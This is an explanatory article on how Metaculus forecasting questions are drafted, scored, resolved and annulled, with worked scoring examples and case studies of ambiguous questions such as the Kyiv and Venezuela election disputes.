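# How Metaculus questions are written and resolved, and why questions about AI are hard to pin down

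## What a Metaculus question is and why its wording matters

Metaculus is a forecasting website. Its users assign probabilities to future events, from election results to the date of the first human landing on Mars, and the site scores their forecasts once the outcome is known. Anthony Aguirre and Gregory Laughlin, two physicists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, created it with a former postdoc, Max Wainwright, according to Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, written when the site was new and had about 1,300 participants. An entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, dates the founding to November 2015.

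To forecast on a yes-or-no question, a user sets a slider to a probability between 0.1% and 99.9% and can change it as news arrives until the question closes. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction, the median of users' latest forecasts with more weight on recent ones. Some forecasters are now AI bots, which Metaculus leaves out of the community prediction by default. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots and found the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a lead that could easily be due to chance.

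Metaculus resembles a prediction market, but it asks forecasters for a probability directly. On a market, traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, and the price serves as the probability. Nobody stakes money on Metaculus, although some tournaments pay prizes ($5,000 in the Metaculus Cup for fall 2026). Gaia Dempsey, then chief executive of Metaculus, argued in 2023 that traders seek profit while forecasters seek the truth, though that description flatters her own company. Metaculus differs more from an opinion poll, which asks what people think or want. Nobody can mark an answer to "How worried are you about the environment?" right or wrong. The November 2026 version of the Metaculus FAQ contrasts this with a question on whether Brent crude oil would top $140 a barrel before May 2022, which has a right answer that anyone can look up.

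So a question works only if someone can say afterwards what the answer was. Its resolution criteria set out which outcomes count as which answer. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) complained that both prediction markets and Metaculus keep catching people out by "gaming resolution criteria". His complaint is more a jibe than a finding, but he is right to focus on the criteria.

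### Question types and the parts of a page

Metaculus offers six main formats.

| Type | What the forecaster enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | One probability, for Yes | Will the US unemployment rate stay above 5% through November 2021? (Resolved No) |
| Multiple choice | A probability for each option, adding up to 100% | Who will be Japan's next Prime Minister? |
| Numeric | A curve over a range of values | The four-week average of initial jobless claims in July 2021 (resolved as 395,000) |
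| Date | A curve over a range of dates | When will the World Health Organization next declare an international health emergency? (July 23, 2022) |
| Group | A separate forecast for each subquestion | Will X happen by 2025? By 2026? By 2027? |
| Conditional pair | Two probabilities, one for each outcome of another question | Will it rain tomorrow if it rains today? And if it stays dry today? |

An author can spoil a question by choosing the wrong question type. The options of a multiple choice question must exclude each other and cover every possibility, because exactly one must turn out to be correct. If two outcomes could both come true, Metaculus recommends a question group, whose subquestions are resolved and scored separately. The community's probabilities in a group need not add up to 100%, even when only one of the outcomes can happen.

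Numeric and date questions need a range, and the author decides whether each end is open or closed. Forecasters can't assign any probability beyond a closed end, which suits a candidate's vote share because it must be between 0 and 100%. If an end is open, the answer can fall beyond it. A question on the peak of US core inflation in 2021 resolved as "> 6.5" because its range stopped at 6.5%. In a conditional pair, Metaculus always annuls the forecast whose condition isn't met. For example, if a pair forecasts tomorrow's weather both with and without rain today, and it does rain today, Metaculus scores only the forecast that assumed rain, once tomorrow's weather is known.

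Question pages of every format have the same pieces of text. The title states the question in one line. The background explains why the question matters and what a newcomer needs to know. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* (June 2026 version) recommends that it be at least 100 words. The resolution criteria state how and when the question will resolve. The fine print, which is optional but equally binding, holds detailed conditions that would clutter the criteria.

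The background section is there to help forecasters, but only the resolution criteria determine the answer, even if the two conflict. A forecaster who relies on a loosely worded title may therefore predict something other than what the criteria describe. To prevent this, Metaculus moderators check that the title makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than the criteria.

### From draft to resolution

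Any logged-in user can propose a question, and Metaculus staff launch many themselves. The author can edit the text while it is a draft or awaiting review. Community Moderators, who are elected volunteers, then review it, typically within a week or two. They can ask for revisions, edit the wording themselves and accept the question for publication. An accepted question first appears as "upcoming". During this stage, people can read it and comment but can't forecast yet, and moderators can still change it.

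Forecasting starts on the open date. From then on, only admins, the staff members with authority to resolve questions, can edit the text. They mostly leave it alone, because people have already forecast on the old wording and could lose points if the meaning changed. When admins do change something, they typically note it on the page and in the comments. Metaculus also hides the community prediction for a while after the question opens, to keep the first few forecasts from anchoring the rest.

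Forecasting stops on the close date. The resolution date is when the author expects the answer to be known, and it is often only a non-binding guess. An admin then compares events with the criteria and resolves the question, which means declaring its official answer. For a few unusually important questions, a named person or group called a Resolution Council does this instead. The site then works out the scores. If the facts are too unclear or the text gives no usable instruction, the admin can resolve the question as Ambiguous or annul it, and nobody receives a score.

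The author has no part in that last decision. Metaculus tells authors not to give themselves any authority over the answer. It resolves questions by the written text whenever it can, so anything the author meant but didn't write has little effect.

### The clairvoyance test

Metaculus recommends checking a draft question by asking whether a genuine clairvoyant, able to see the future, could say definitively whether its criteria came true. It credits this test to Philip Tetlock, a political scientist known for his research on forecasting. Because the clairvoyant has no uncertainty about events, any hesitation must come from the question's wording.

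Metaculus's guidelines give three examples of questions that a clairvoyant would struggle to answer. One is "Will the US decline as a world power?" A clairvoyant could know every trade figure and treaty of the coming decades and still not know what counts as decline. Another is whether Country X will be at war with Country Y, which is hard to settle because countries now seldom declare war and instead conduct "police actions" or "special military operations". The last is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The clairvoyant would need a definition of an AI's goal and a way to tell whether people had supplied it.

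Metaculus suggests replacing the vague question with several specific ones. For American decline, it proposes asking whether the United States will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's yearly GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar will lose its place as the leading reserve currency, and whether federal debt held by the public will pass 200% of GDP. These are specific enough for a clairvoyant to work with, but they are still incomplete. Only the GDP question has a deadline and a source, and without a deadline the dollar question could never resolve No. Metaculus doesn't write similar replacements for the questions about war or the AI's goals.

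The remedy also has a drawback, because the three answers can conflict. If the debt passes 200% while the dollar stays dominant, somebody still has to judge whether the country has declined. Sylvain Chevalier, of Metaculus, wrote in a post about the site's plans that precise questions tend to be too narrow to be useful, and broad ones too poorly specified to forecast. He proposes an index, which combines many precise questions into one weighted number and leaves the questions and the arithmetic open to inspection. An index makes the judgment visible, but someone must still decide how much weight to give the dollar relative to the debt.

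### What two readings cost

How much harm a vague word does depends on how Metaculus keeps score. Its simplest measure is the baseline score, which compares a forecast with a coin toss. For a binary question it is

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually happened. A forecast of 50% earns 0 and certainty in the right answer would earn 100. Every halving of p costs 100 points, so being confidently wrong is very expensive. The formula appears in an equivalent form in the April 2024 copy of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, and it reproduces the figures in the August 2026 version of Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*: a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the question resolves Yes and −132 if it resolves No, and the worst possible score, for giving the truth 0.1%, is −897.

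This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters maximize their expected score by entering the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely has an expected score of +28 if they enter 80% and +21 if they enter 90%.

Honest forecasters can still give very different forecasts if a word in the question has two meanings. Suppose the moderators had approved the bad question about war, which asked whether Country X will be at war with Country Y before January 1, 2028. Troops are gathering at the border. Ruth takes "war" to mean sustained fighting between the two armies and forecasts 90%. Tom takes it to mean a declared war and forecasts 20%. They may agree on every fact about the troops and the governments, and even on the odds that shooting will start.

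Fighting breaks out, neither government declares war, and an admin resolves the question Yes. Ruth's score is 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.9), or about +85. Tom's is 100 × (1 + log₂ 0.2), or about −132. If the admin had accepted Tom's reading and resolved the question No, Ruth would have scored about −232 and Tom about +68. These scores apply to forecasts that stand for the whole period the question was scheduled to be open. Metaculus averages scores over that period and counts the time after an early resolution as zero, so a war that began halfway through would halve the scores for Yes. The resolution can also affect prize money, because tournament prizes depend on the peer score, which measures each forecaster against the others. If Ruth and Tom were the only forecasters and their forecasts stood for the whole period, a Yes would give Ruth about +150 and Tom about −150.

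If the admin annuls the question, neither of them gets a score. Metaculus defends this as fair because, when diligent readers reasonably interpret a question differently, one of them is likely to score badly "through no fault of their own". But it also means Ruth gets no credit for predicting the fighting.

The ambiguity also misleads people who never forecast and only look up the number. Ruth and Tom may both think fighting is 90% likely and a declaration 20% likely, but Ruth forecasts 90% and Tom 20% because they read the question differently. If their forecasts have equal weight, the median is 55%, which is not the probability either of them gives to fighting or to a declaration. The same problem can occur in a larger crowd. If six of eleven forecasters read the question as Ruth does and five as Tom does, the median is 90%, leaving aside the extra weight for recent forecasts. If one of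 the six then rereads the criteria and switches to Tom's reading, the median drops to 20%, even though there has been no news from the border.

A forecast of 55% would be honest for someone who sees both meanings, shares Ruth's and Tom's estimates, and thinks an admin equally likely to choose either reading, because half of 90% plus half of 20% is 55%. But that forecast is as much about how Metaculus staff will read a word as about a war, and its expected baseline score is less than one point. If the question defined "war" clearly, the same person with the same knowledge could expect about +53 on Ruth's meaning, or +28 on Tom's.

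## Writing the criteria, fine print, sources and dates

Ruth and Tom read the same question differently because its author didn't define "war". Metaculus has two sets of rules for catching such problems before anyone forecasts. Authors get the submission guidelines, while moderators work from the *Question Approval Checklist*, a shorter list with a reason for each item. Moderators can make exceptions, but Metaculus suggests they ask a colleague first.

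### Resolution criteria

Metaculus wants criteria that leave little discretion to whoever resolves the question. Authors do this mostly by defining terms, and Metaculus tells them in its guidelines not to worry about being too pedantic. Suppose a question is about whether a city will finish a new metro line before 2030. The author has to decide whether "finish" means laying the last track or carrying the first paying passenger, which could happen a year apart.

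The criteria should also state which answer each plausible edge case leads to. For example, the line might open with two of its twelve stations shut, or run for one free weekend and close again. It's easy to overlook the possibility that the event has already happened. Metaculus' *FAQ* gives the example of a question on whether Facebook would introduce, before 2026, a feature explaining its news feed recommendations. Facebook had introduced one before the question opened, but the author didn't know.

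A yes-or-no question also needs a clear way to resolve No. Authors can forget this because news reports seldom announce that something didn't happen. For the metro line, the criteria could state that the question resolves No if the operator's website shows no opening before the deadline.

Metaculus rejects questions that would take an admin more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they are important enough to justify the work. For example, a question about the metro's passenger numbers is fine if the operator publishes them, but not if an admin would have to reconstruct them from ticket sales.

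A drawback of this limit is that it steers question writers toward whatever somebody already counts. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" if its literal wording doesn't match its intent. It accepts a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for what the writer cares about, if the two are closely related. Media reports are a good proxy for who won a presidential election, but passenger numbers are a weaker one for whether a metro line was worth building.

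### The title and the fine print

Rounding, ties and unlikely edge cases belong in the fine print. But the fine print is binding, so an author can also accidentally change the question there. Suppose the title asks whether the metro line will open before 2030, and the fine print requires all twelve stations to be open. Anyone who reads only the title will overestimate the chance of a Yes, and a journalist who quotes the community prediction under that title will make the forecasters look too pessimistic.

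The author can put the twelve stations in the title or drop the condition. Metaculus recommends removing any complicating detail that doesn't make the question more insightful. An author can do this and still follow the advice not to worry about pedantry by defining the title's words in pedantic detail and adding no other conditions.

Writing good resolution criteria is harder than it sounds. A contributor to *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* writes that it is not uncommon for a Metaculus question to have a fairly clear answer that differs from the official one because of a technicality. The contributor also cites a market about debt, run by the prediction platform Kalshi, in which many traders lost real money over such a mismatch.

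### Choosing a source

*Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions about 2026, improves a question about Congress in two steps. It first replaces "Will Congress do a good job?", which is a matter of opinion, with the factual question of whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026. Pollsters publish different ratings, so the final version uses the first update of the *New York Times* approval tracker after that date.

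Metaculus prefers sources that publish figures regularly and will still be available when the question resolves. If no agency tracks the event, the author can ask for a "credible source", a term Metaculus defines site-wide. The definition covers journalism, academic work and information from bodies responsible for the subject, as long as the information's accuracy isn't significantly disputed. Unsourced claims in blogs or on social media generally don't count.

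An author who names a source must still decide whether the question is about the source or about the world. Someone who asks how many Americans will die of COVID-19 in 2021 "according to the CDC", the US public health agency, probably wants to know the number of deaths, and the CDC is a good place to look it up. Someone who asks when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the pandemic is asking about the announcement, which could come while the virus is still spreading. The difference matters when a source makes a mistake. If the CDC counted one state's deaths twice, whoever asked the first question would presumably want the corrected number.

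By default, Metaculus assumes that a question's author wants it resolved by what actually happened, even if the named source is wrong. If admins judge a source to be defunct, obsolete, inadequate or wrong, they try to replace it with an equivalent, though they may annul the question instead. For example, this protects people who forecast an epidemic well from a clerical error at the CDC, but it requires an admin to decide that the CDC is wrong. An author who wants to avoid this can write that the question tracks the CDC's publications regardless of apparent errors or what anyone else publishes. The author can also rule out a substitute by writing that the question resolves as Ambiguous if the source disappears.

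A source can also change its method. The Global Study on Homicide estimated 5.8 homicides per 100,000 people in 2021, while the website Our World in Data, using other data, reported 5.0. If Our World in Data switched to the study's figures, the answer to a question on whether its rate would exceed 5.5 could change from No to Yes even if murders had not increased. When the question doesn't cover such a change, admins accept the new figures if they consider the change minor. If the change is substantial, they generally use figures from the old method or a credible source with similar estimates, and annul the question if they find neither.

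Naming a fallback source in advance is safer. Metaculus' *Question Template*, from the early months of the pandemic, does this in a sample question about how many people would file for unemployment in the United States before March 11, 2021. The main source is the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the fallback is a *New York Times* article. But the sample doesn't specify a weekly count or a running total, so even with a fallback, people may not know which number to look up. The weekly claims figures also come from a different part of the Labor Department, not the Bureau.

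### Dependence on someone's words or on another question

Metaculus warns against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words. Public figures under pressure to make a statement often choose something vaguer. One of its examples is the question *In the 2020 US Presidential election, when will the losing candidate concede?* (2020), for which the median forecast was November 17. Metaculus resolved it as January 7, 2021, when Donald Trump said in a video that a new administration would take office but didn't say that he had lost. Reasonable people can disagree about whether that is a concession.

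The checklist's other example is Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021), which asked whether a federal body would conclude before June 1, 2022 that the virus came from a laboratory in Hubei, China. The 205 forecasters put the chance at 37%. In August 2021, US intelligence agencies reported that one of them had "moderate confidence" that a laboratory accident was the most likely origin. It is unclear whether that counts as a conclusion. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous in December, almost six months before the deadline.

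In Metaculus' experience, even broad definitions don't prevent bitter arguments in such cases. It recommends asking about concrete actions, or about words with a formal meaning. An author interested in the transfer of power could ask when Congress will certify the result.

Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, defined the word in its question *Will a major party's presidential campaign concede defeat in the 2024 election* (2024). A campaign could concede by acknowledging that its opponent would be certified as the winner, and the question would stay open for 24 hours in case the campaign took it back. The question closed the day after the election, so the definition wasn't tested by a long standoff like the one in 2020. The page for Metaculus' *Will either Joe Biden or Donald Trump concede in the 2020 US* (2020) links to questions on whether losing candidates in later elections will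 refuse to concede.

Metaculus also discourages authors from making one question depend on the resolution of another. Linking to the other question takes less space than writing out its criteria, but it hides them from forecasters, and any flaw in them affects both questions. Copying the criteria out gives readers another chance to find the flaw. Conditional pairs are a deliberate exception, since each one joins two existing questions.

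### Dates, ranges and units

A question's text must state the period it covers. Metaculus wants absolute dates, such as "before January 1, 2040", because many questions stay open for years. Someone who finds a question in 2036 shouldn't have to work out when its author wrote "in the next ten years".

Metaculus prefers "before" to "by", since it's unclear whether "by June 30" includes June 30. "Before June 30" means before the first moment of that day in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), unless the question names another time zone. A treaty signed in New York at 8 p.m. on December 31, 2029 would miss a deadline of "before January 1, 2030", because it would already be 1 a.m. on January 1 in UTC. Metaculus doesn't always follow its own advice, and the same FAQ uses "Will X happen by 2025?" to illustrate question groups.

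Some answers are less precise than the scale on which people forecast. If the question's author gives no instruction, admins use the midpoint of the period, such as noon UTC for a day or January 15 for January. This makes little difference on a question that covers 30 years, but it can change the scores on one that covers a week.

For numeric and date questions, Metaculus recommends a range just wide enough that the answer is very unlikely to fall outside it. If there is even a small chance that the answer will fall beyond one end, that end should be open. For example, a range of 30% to 70% for a candidate's share of the vote needs open ends because results such as 29% are possible, even if unlikely.

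Amounts need units, and Metaculus generally prefers to adjust prices for inflation if the resolution date is ten or more years away. Without an adjustment, the answer to whether the average American house will cost $1 million in 2050 depends largely on inflation. At 3% inflation a year, $1 million in 2050 would buy roughly what $490,000 buys in 2026.

### When forecasting should stop

A question that closes too early misses the best-informed forecasts, and one that closes too late lets people forecast after the answer is known. If the answer will arrive at a known time, as with a sports final or a scheduled release of statistics, Metaculus recommends closing the question just before then. If the question is whether something will happen before a deadline, such as a country leaving the European Union before 2030, it should close shortly before the resolution date.

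Metaculus treats a rocket launch differently. Weather can delay the launch by weeks without much effect on the odds of success. The question's author can therefore specify retroactive closing, in which an admin waits until after the launch and then moves the close date back to a time before it. Forecasters like this because they avoid the scores of zero they would usually get for the time after an early resolution.

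Metaculus allows retroactive closing only if the outcome doesn't depend on the timing. Otherwise forecasters could do better by entering a probability they don't believe. Suppose a question asks whether a volcano will erupt in 2027, and everyone knows that it can erupt only on July 1. Nadia thinks there is a 20% chance. Her forecast for January to June covers half the scheduled period, so under normal scoring it has the same weight whether or not the volcano erupts, and she does best by entering 20%.

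With retroactive closing, an eruption would end the question on July 1 with full points, and Nadia's forecast for January to June would determine her entire score. If there were no eruption, the question would stay open until the end of December and that forecast would determine only half of her score. A Yes would thus count twice as much as a No, and her best forecast for those months would be

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × ½) ≈ 33%

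The rocket question doesn't have this problem, because a failed launch closes it just as early as a successful one.

Retroactive closing is unsuitable for an election that the government can call early, because the party in power tends to choose a time that favors it. Metaculus once approved a question on when the number of working satellites in orbit would exceed 5,000, with retroactive closing to the launch of the 5,001st, so the close date would have given away the answer. Admins now ignore such clauses when they resolve a question.

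Metaculus used to have a different closing rule for questions about events that may or may not happen. It told authors to end forecasting one half to two thirds of the way from opening to resolution. A question that ran from January 1, 2027 to January 1, 2030 would have closed between mid-2028 and the start of 2029, at least a year before its resolution date. At the time, forecasters earned points steadily while a question was open and received an extra 50% when it closed, but they missed the extra points if the event happened first. Closing early made that less likely. Metaculus abolished the bonus for questions closing after April 30, 2022. The current guidelines attribute the end of the old closing rule to a change in scoring, but they don't specify which change.

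### Topics that Metaculus restricts

Metaculus doesn't allow questions that aim to predict the death of an individual or a small group, however well they are written. One example in the checklist is a question about when nobody who has walked on another world will still be alive, which amounts to predicting when a few retired astronauts will die. Metaculus suggests asking about future space missions instead. It does accept a question about the next vacancy on the US Supreme Court, because the vacancy matters to the public and a justice may well leave for reasons other than death.

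Question writers should also consider what someone would have to do to bring about a particular answer. If it would take an illegal or harmful act, as with a question on whether a certain building will burn down, the question is usually unsuitable. Community Moderators can make exceptions when the public interest is clear, so questions about wars can be allowed.

A question can also do harm when nobody is trying to influence the answer. If forecasters put the chance of a bank's failure at 80%, they could frighten its customers into withdrawing their money and so help cause it to fail. Other questions create an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. For instance, the background to a question about engineered viruses could lead readers to dangerous methods.

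### From a vague draft to a finished question

The following question is an invented illustration, not one from Metaculus. The author is worried about climate change and starts with "Will it get much hotter soon?" A clairvoyant would need to know where, by how much and by when. After several revisions, the question looks like this:

| Part | Finished text | Rules behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will 2027 be hotter than every earlier year on record, according to NASA? | Use absolute dates; claim neither more nor less than the criteria |
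| Resolution criteria | This question resolves Yes if NASA's table of global surface temperatures (GISTEMP, land and ocean combined) shows a higher average for January to December 2027 than for any earlier year. Otherwise it resolves No. | Define terms; name an authoritative source; give both answers a clear route |
| Fine print | Admins will compare the figures to a hundredth of a degree Celsius. A tie for first place resolves No. The first version of the table with a full-year figure for 2027 is decisive, regardless of later revisions, apparent errors or other agencies' figures. | Cover edge cases; specify units; override the default in favor of the truth |
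| Fallback | If NASA publishes no full-year figure before March 1, 2028 (UTC), admins will make the same comparison using annual averages from the European Union's Copernicus Climate Change Service. If Copernicus has published none before that date either, the question resolves as Ambiguous. | Plan for a missing source |
| Dates | Opens January 10, 2027; closes January 1, 2028; expected to resolve by January 31, 2028 | Close before the release of the data |

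The author cares about the planet's temperature rather than about NASA, but overriding the default is useful because agencies' estimates can differ by enough to change the ranking. NASA found that 2020 tied with 2016 as the hottest year, while another US agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, ranked 2020 second. The override spares an admin from having to choose between them in a close year. The admin only has to compare one number with the column of earlier years, which should take far less than 15 minutes.

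The rewrite also leaves out the size of the increase. The year 2027 could set a record by a hundredth of a degree, which nobody would call "much hotter". If the size of the increase matters more than the record, a numeric question about the average temperature in 2027 would be better.

The close date is a compromise because NASA usually publishes the full-year figure in January, but monthly figures released during the year may make the answer fairly obvious by December. Under the obsolete closing policy, authors had a relatively free choice of close date for questions whose answers gradually become clearer. The current guidelines have no such category, so the author treats the question as one about a scheduled release and closes it at the end of the year.

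## How questions are resolved, disputed and annulled

An admin has to do little more than read a table to resolve the climate question. Disputes tend to arise when something happens that the question's author didn't foresee, and someone then has to decide what the text means.

### How admins decide

In the October 2025 copy of its FAQ, Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. By forecasting, people agree that these criteria will determine their scores, so admins start from the written text and look for a reasonable interpretation. The background section isn't part of the contract, though admins need it to make sense of the criteria on some older questions.

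A reasonable interpretation can include common sense. Metaculus gives the hypothetical example of a question asking whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. Hiroshima and Nagasaki arguably satisfy the literal wording, but everyone understands that the question is about a new detonation. Common sense doesn't always settle the matter, though. Metaculus took the question about Facebook's news feed to be about the first time Facebook introduced such a feature, which had already happened, and resolved it as Ambiguous. An admin could perhaps have read "a feature" as "another feature" instead.

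Forecasters who notice a flaw can alert the admins in the comments. Admins usually avoid changing open questions, but they are more willing to clarify one if it opened recently, its criteria contradict each other, or the clarification fills a gap without substantially changing the meaning. Suppose the criteria for the metro line don't mention free trial weekends. An admin who says in the question's first week that they don't count does little harm, but the same clarification a month before the deadline, just after a free weekend, would practically decide the question.

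Metaculus requires stronger evidence from people who first report a flaw in a question after forecasting has closed, because it wants to hear about problems while it can still fix them. The rule also makes it harder for forecasters to wait until they know they have lost before claiming that a question is ambiguous.

Admins sometimes change a resolution after announcing it. They may do so if they find it was wrong given the information available at the time. Some questions allow for a change from the start. For example, an election question can resolve on the first reported result, so that forecasters get their scores promptly, and resolve again if the final count differs.

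### Ambiguous and Annulled

Admins have two ways to end a question without scoring anyone. They resolve it as Ambiguous if it is unclear what happened, perhaps because news reports conflict or a data source has disappeared. They annul it if the facts are clear but the question doesn't specify how to treat them. Before Metaculus introduced annulment in April 2023, it used "Ambiguous" for both situations, so readers can't tell from the label on an older question which one applied.

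For example, Metaculus resolved *If Kyiv falls in 2022, when will it happen?* (2022), by the users stanulamstan and AlyssaStevens, as Ambiguous on January 1, 2023, although Kyiv clearly hadn't fallen. The premise of Metaculus' *If Erdoğan loses the 2023 presidential election, will he abdicate the presidency?* was just as clearly false once Erdoğan won that May, but Metaculus annulled that question.

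The FAQ describes four common causes of these resolutions. The first is that there is no clear consensus about what happened, as with the question *Will Russian troops enter Kyiv, Ukraine before December 31, 2022?* Russian forces attacked the city's outskirts in the first weeks of the invasion and then withdrew from the region. It never became clear whether enough of them had entered the city to count. Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous, and none of its 760 forecasters received a score.

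Forecasts on that question had been hard to interpret for months. On March 21, 2022, the community prediction stood at 92%, while traders on Insight, a real-money prediction market, put an almost identical question at 52%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022), Scott Alexander could find only one difference between the questions, which was that Insight required two media sources and Metaculus one. He doubted that this could explain the 40-point gap. In May, Metaculus (2022) opened a second question, on whether the first would resolve ambiguously. Its 28 forecasters put the chance at 50%.

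Other questions fail because they are underspecified. The Metaculus question *Will voter turnout for the 2023 presidential elections in Guatemala increase* compares turnout with 2019, but Guatemala held two rounds of voting in both years and the title doesn't specify which round counts. Turnout fell slightly in the first round and rose slightly in the runoff, so the two readings give opposite answers. This is a likely reason Metaculus annulled the question.

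A question can also rest on an assumption that turns out to be false. In March 2022, China Eastern Airlines Flight 5735 crashed in southern China, killing all 132 people on board. Metaculus' *Will a technical problem be identified as the cause of the crash* (2022) assumed that investigators would publish a cause. In November 2022, with no cause published, Metaculus resolved the question as Ambiguous. More than three years later, Regan (2026) reported for CNN that China's aviation regulator had still not addressed what caused the plane to dive, although newly released data suggested that someone in the cockpit might have cut off the fuel. The case would also fit under the lack of a clear consensus, and Metaculus acknowledges that its categories overlap.

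### When a question can't resolve No

The fourth cause is what Metaculus calls imbalanced outcomes, where a question can realistically only resolve Yes or be annulled. Metaculus does accept questions that lean toward No, for instance because proof of the event would be hard to find, as long as there is a clear way to resolve them either Yes or No.

The Kyiv question had reached that point by May 2022. Nobody could rule out that enough troops had already entered, so the question could not resolve as No even if no Russian soldier came near the city for the rest of the year. Only a new, undisputed entry could have settled the question, with a Yes.

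Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening, and Metaculus will annul the question if it doesn't happen. The expected baseline score for a forecast of p is then

0.1 × 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

because the other 90% of cases score nothing. This rises with p all the way to the highest forecast the site allows. A forecaster who enters 99.9% can expect about +10 points. One who honestly enters 10% can expect about −23, and would do better not to forecast at all. If the question could resolve No, the honest forecast would have an expected score of +53 and the 99.9% forecast one of about −797.

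A weaker imbalance still distorts forecasts. If admins resolve the question No in a third of the cases where the event doesn't happen, and annul it in the rest, the best forecast is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓) = 25%

Annulment doesn't have this effect if it is equally likely whether or not the event happens. It then reduces every forecaster's expected score by the same proportion, so forecasters still do best by reporting the probability they believe.

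Metaculus has to annul an imbalanced question even if the event later happens. Otherwise, forecasters would learn to enter 99.9% whenever a question could not resolve No.

### The letter and the spirit

Annulling a question does little to help people who wanted to know the answer. Juan Gil, who wrote *Types of specification problems in forecasting* as an intern at the research organization Rethink Priorities, says that a question can be ambiguous, misaligned with its author's intent, or uncompelling, meaning that it doesn't interest enough forecasters. Lack of interest is a particular problem on a site where most forecasters work for free.

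Gil's example of an ambiguous question is a bet made in 2016 on whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100 by the end of 2021. One candidate was a company's test kitchen that at first gave its food away. The two bettors had to find an arbiter to decide what "restaurant", "regularly" and "sell" meant, and the arbiter wasn't certain of the verdict.

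Gil's example of misalignment comes from the betting exchange TradeSports, where people traded on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the rules required the US Department of Defense to confirm that a missile had left North Korean airspace, and the department refused to comment. TradeSports resolved the market No, and its spokesman said that traders were obliged to know the rules. Gil doesn't consider the choice of source an obvious blunder, because the department normally seemed a good proxy. Metaculus might well have resolved the question Yes, since its admins can replace an inadequate source unless the question's text forbids it.

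Following the spirit of a question can be just as frustrating. *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* describes a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money and the creator of each market decides its outcome. During an annual event on the forum LessWrong, users can press a red button to take down the home page, and traders bet on how much of the day would pass before someone did. Within hours, someone pressed the button and the page went down, but a bug had let unauthorized users press it. The creator decided that this didn't count, to the dismay of a trader who had relied on the wording, and later canceled the market and returned everyone's play money.

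David Manheim argues in *Systematizing Epistemics* that intent should have more weight. He compares forecasting with accounting, where American standards rely on detailed rules and international ones more on general principles. Detailed rules are predictable but fail in new situations. He writes that forecasters usually want such rules, while the people who read the forecasts want an answer to the question the author had in mind. For instance, a question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 could become one about how fast governments rolled out tests.

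Manheim would resolve a question by its author's intent only when the wording is ambiguous. He would also have authors explain their intent in the question where that helps. In a discussion below the post, he contrasts two questions about gun control. The first is whether the Democrats will pass H.R. 2280 with 51 votes in the Senate. This is precise, but it would resolve No if Congress put the same measure into another bill. The second is whether Congress will enact a bill like H.R. 2280 that limits straw purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another. This is closer to what people care about, but Manheim concedes that it is harder to resolve.

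A reader replied that this approach works only in small groups of like-minded people, because wording that is clear to some is unclear to others. The reader had once seen a forecaster puzzle over a question that both the reader and the question's author found completely unambiguous. Manheim supports the objection in his post, where he says that ambiguity doesn't work in a large and varied group.

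Manheim and Metaculus would both follow clear wording, including any intent the author states in the criteria. When the wording is ambiguous and the author never wrote down its purpose, Manheim would try to work out the purpose, while Metaculus would often annul the question. Annulment seems fairer to forecasters when hundreds of strangers are taking part, though it leaves readers without an answer.

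A resolution rule that looks precise may still allow opposite answers, as happened with Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024. Nicolás Maduro's government declared him the winner, but the opposition published more credible figures showing that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won. According to *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful*, the prediction market Polymarket named official information from Venezuela as its primary source but also accepted a consensus of credible reporting. Metaculus named the official results "or other credible sources". Polymarket resolved its market, on which people had bet about $6 million, in favor of González, while Metaculus resolved its question in favor of Maduro.

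Before the decision, Maduro's price on Polymarket fell from 75% on August 2 to 57% on August 5. The election was already over, so traders were mostly betting on how Polymarket would read its own rules. Manifold had avoided the problem by asking whom the electoral council would declare the winner, although the answer to that question couldn't establish who had won the most votes.

### Resolution Councils

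A Resolution Council is a person or group named in advance to resolve a question by judgment. Metaculus reserves these councils for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. The council chooses the answer that best fits the question and its criteria. If a member is unavailable, Metaculus may appoint a replacement.

This seems inconsistent with the site's other rules. In its November 2024 guidelines, Metaculus says that only admins should be responsible for resolving questions, and it forbids authors to give that authority to other community members. The checklist for moderators, however, allows an outside party to resolve a question, which usually means that the party publishes a figure. Perhaps the simplest way to reconcile the rules is to assume that Metaculus can appoint a judge but ordinary authors can't. Authors do resolve their own private questions, but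 these don't affect anyone's ranking.

A council lets question writers ask about something important that no statistic measures. Gil similarly writes that some ambiguity can be useful if a trusted arbiter will resolve the question in the intended spirit. The drawback is that forecasters have to predict the arbiter's decision as well as the event. This matters little if the verdict will be obvious to any sensible person, but councils are mainly needed for questions where it won't be.

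### How often questions fail

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could write more reliable questions. Their system fed 2,500 news articles and company forecasts to AI agents, which searched the web and drafted 14,073 questions. Other agents checked the drafts for quality, ambiguity and whether an AI could resolve them. The researchers then removed the weaker drafts and duplicates, leaving 1,499 questions, about one in nine.

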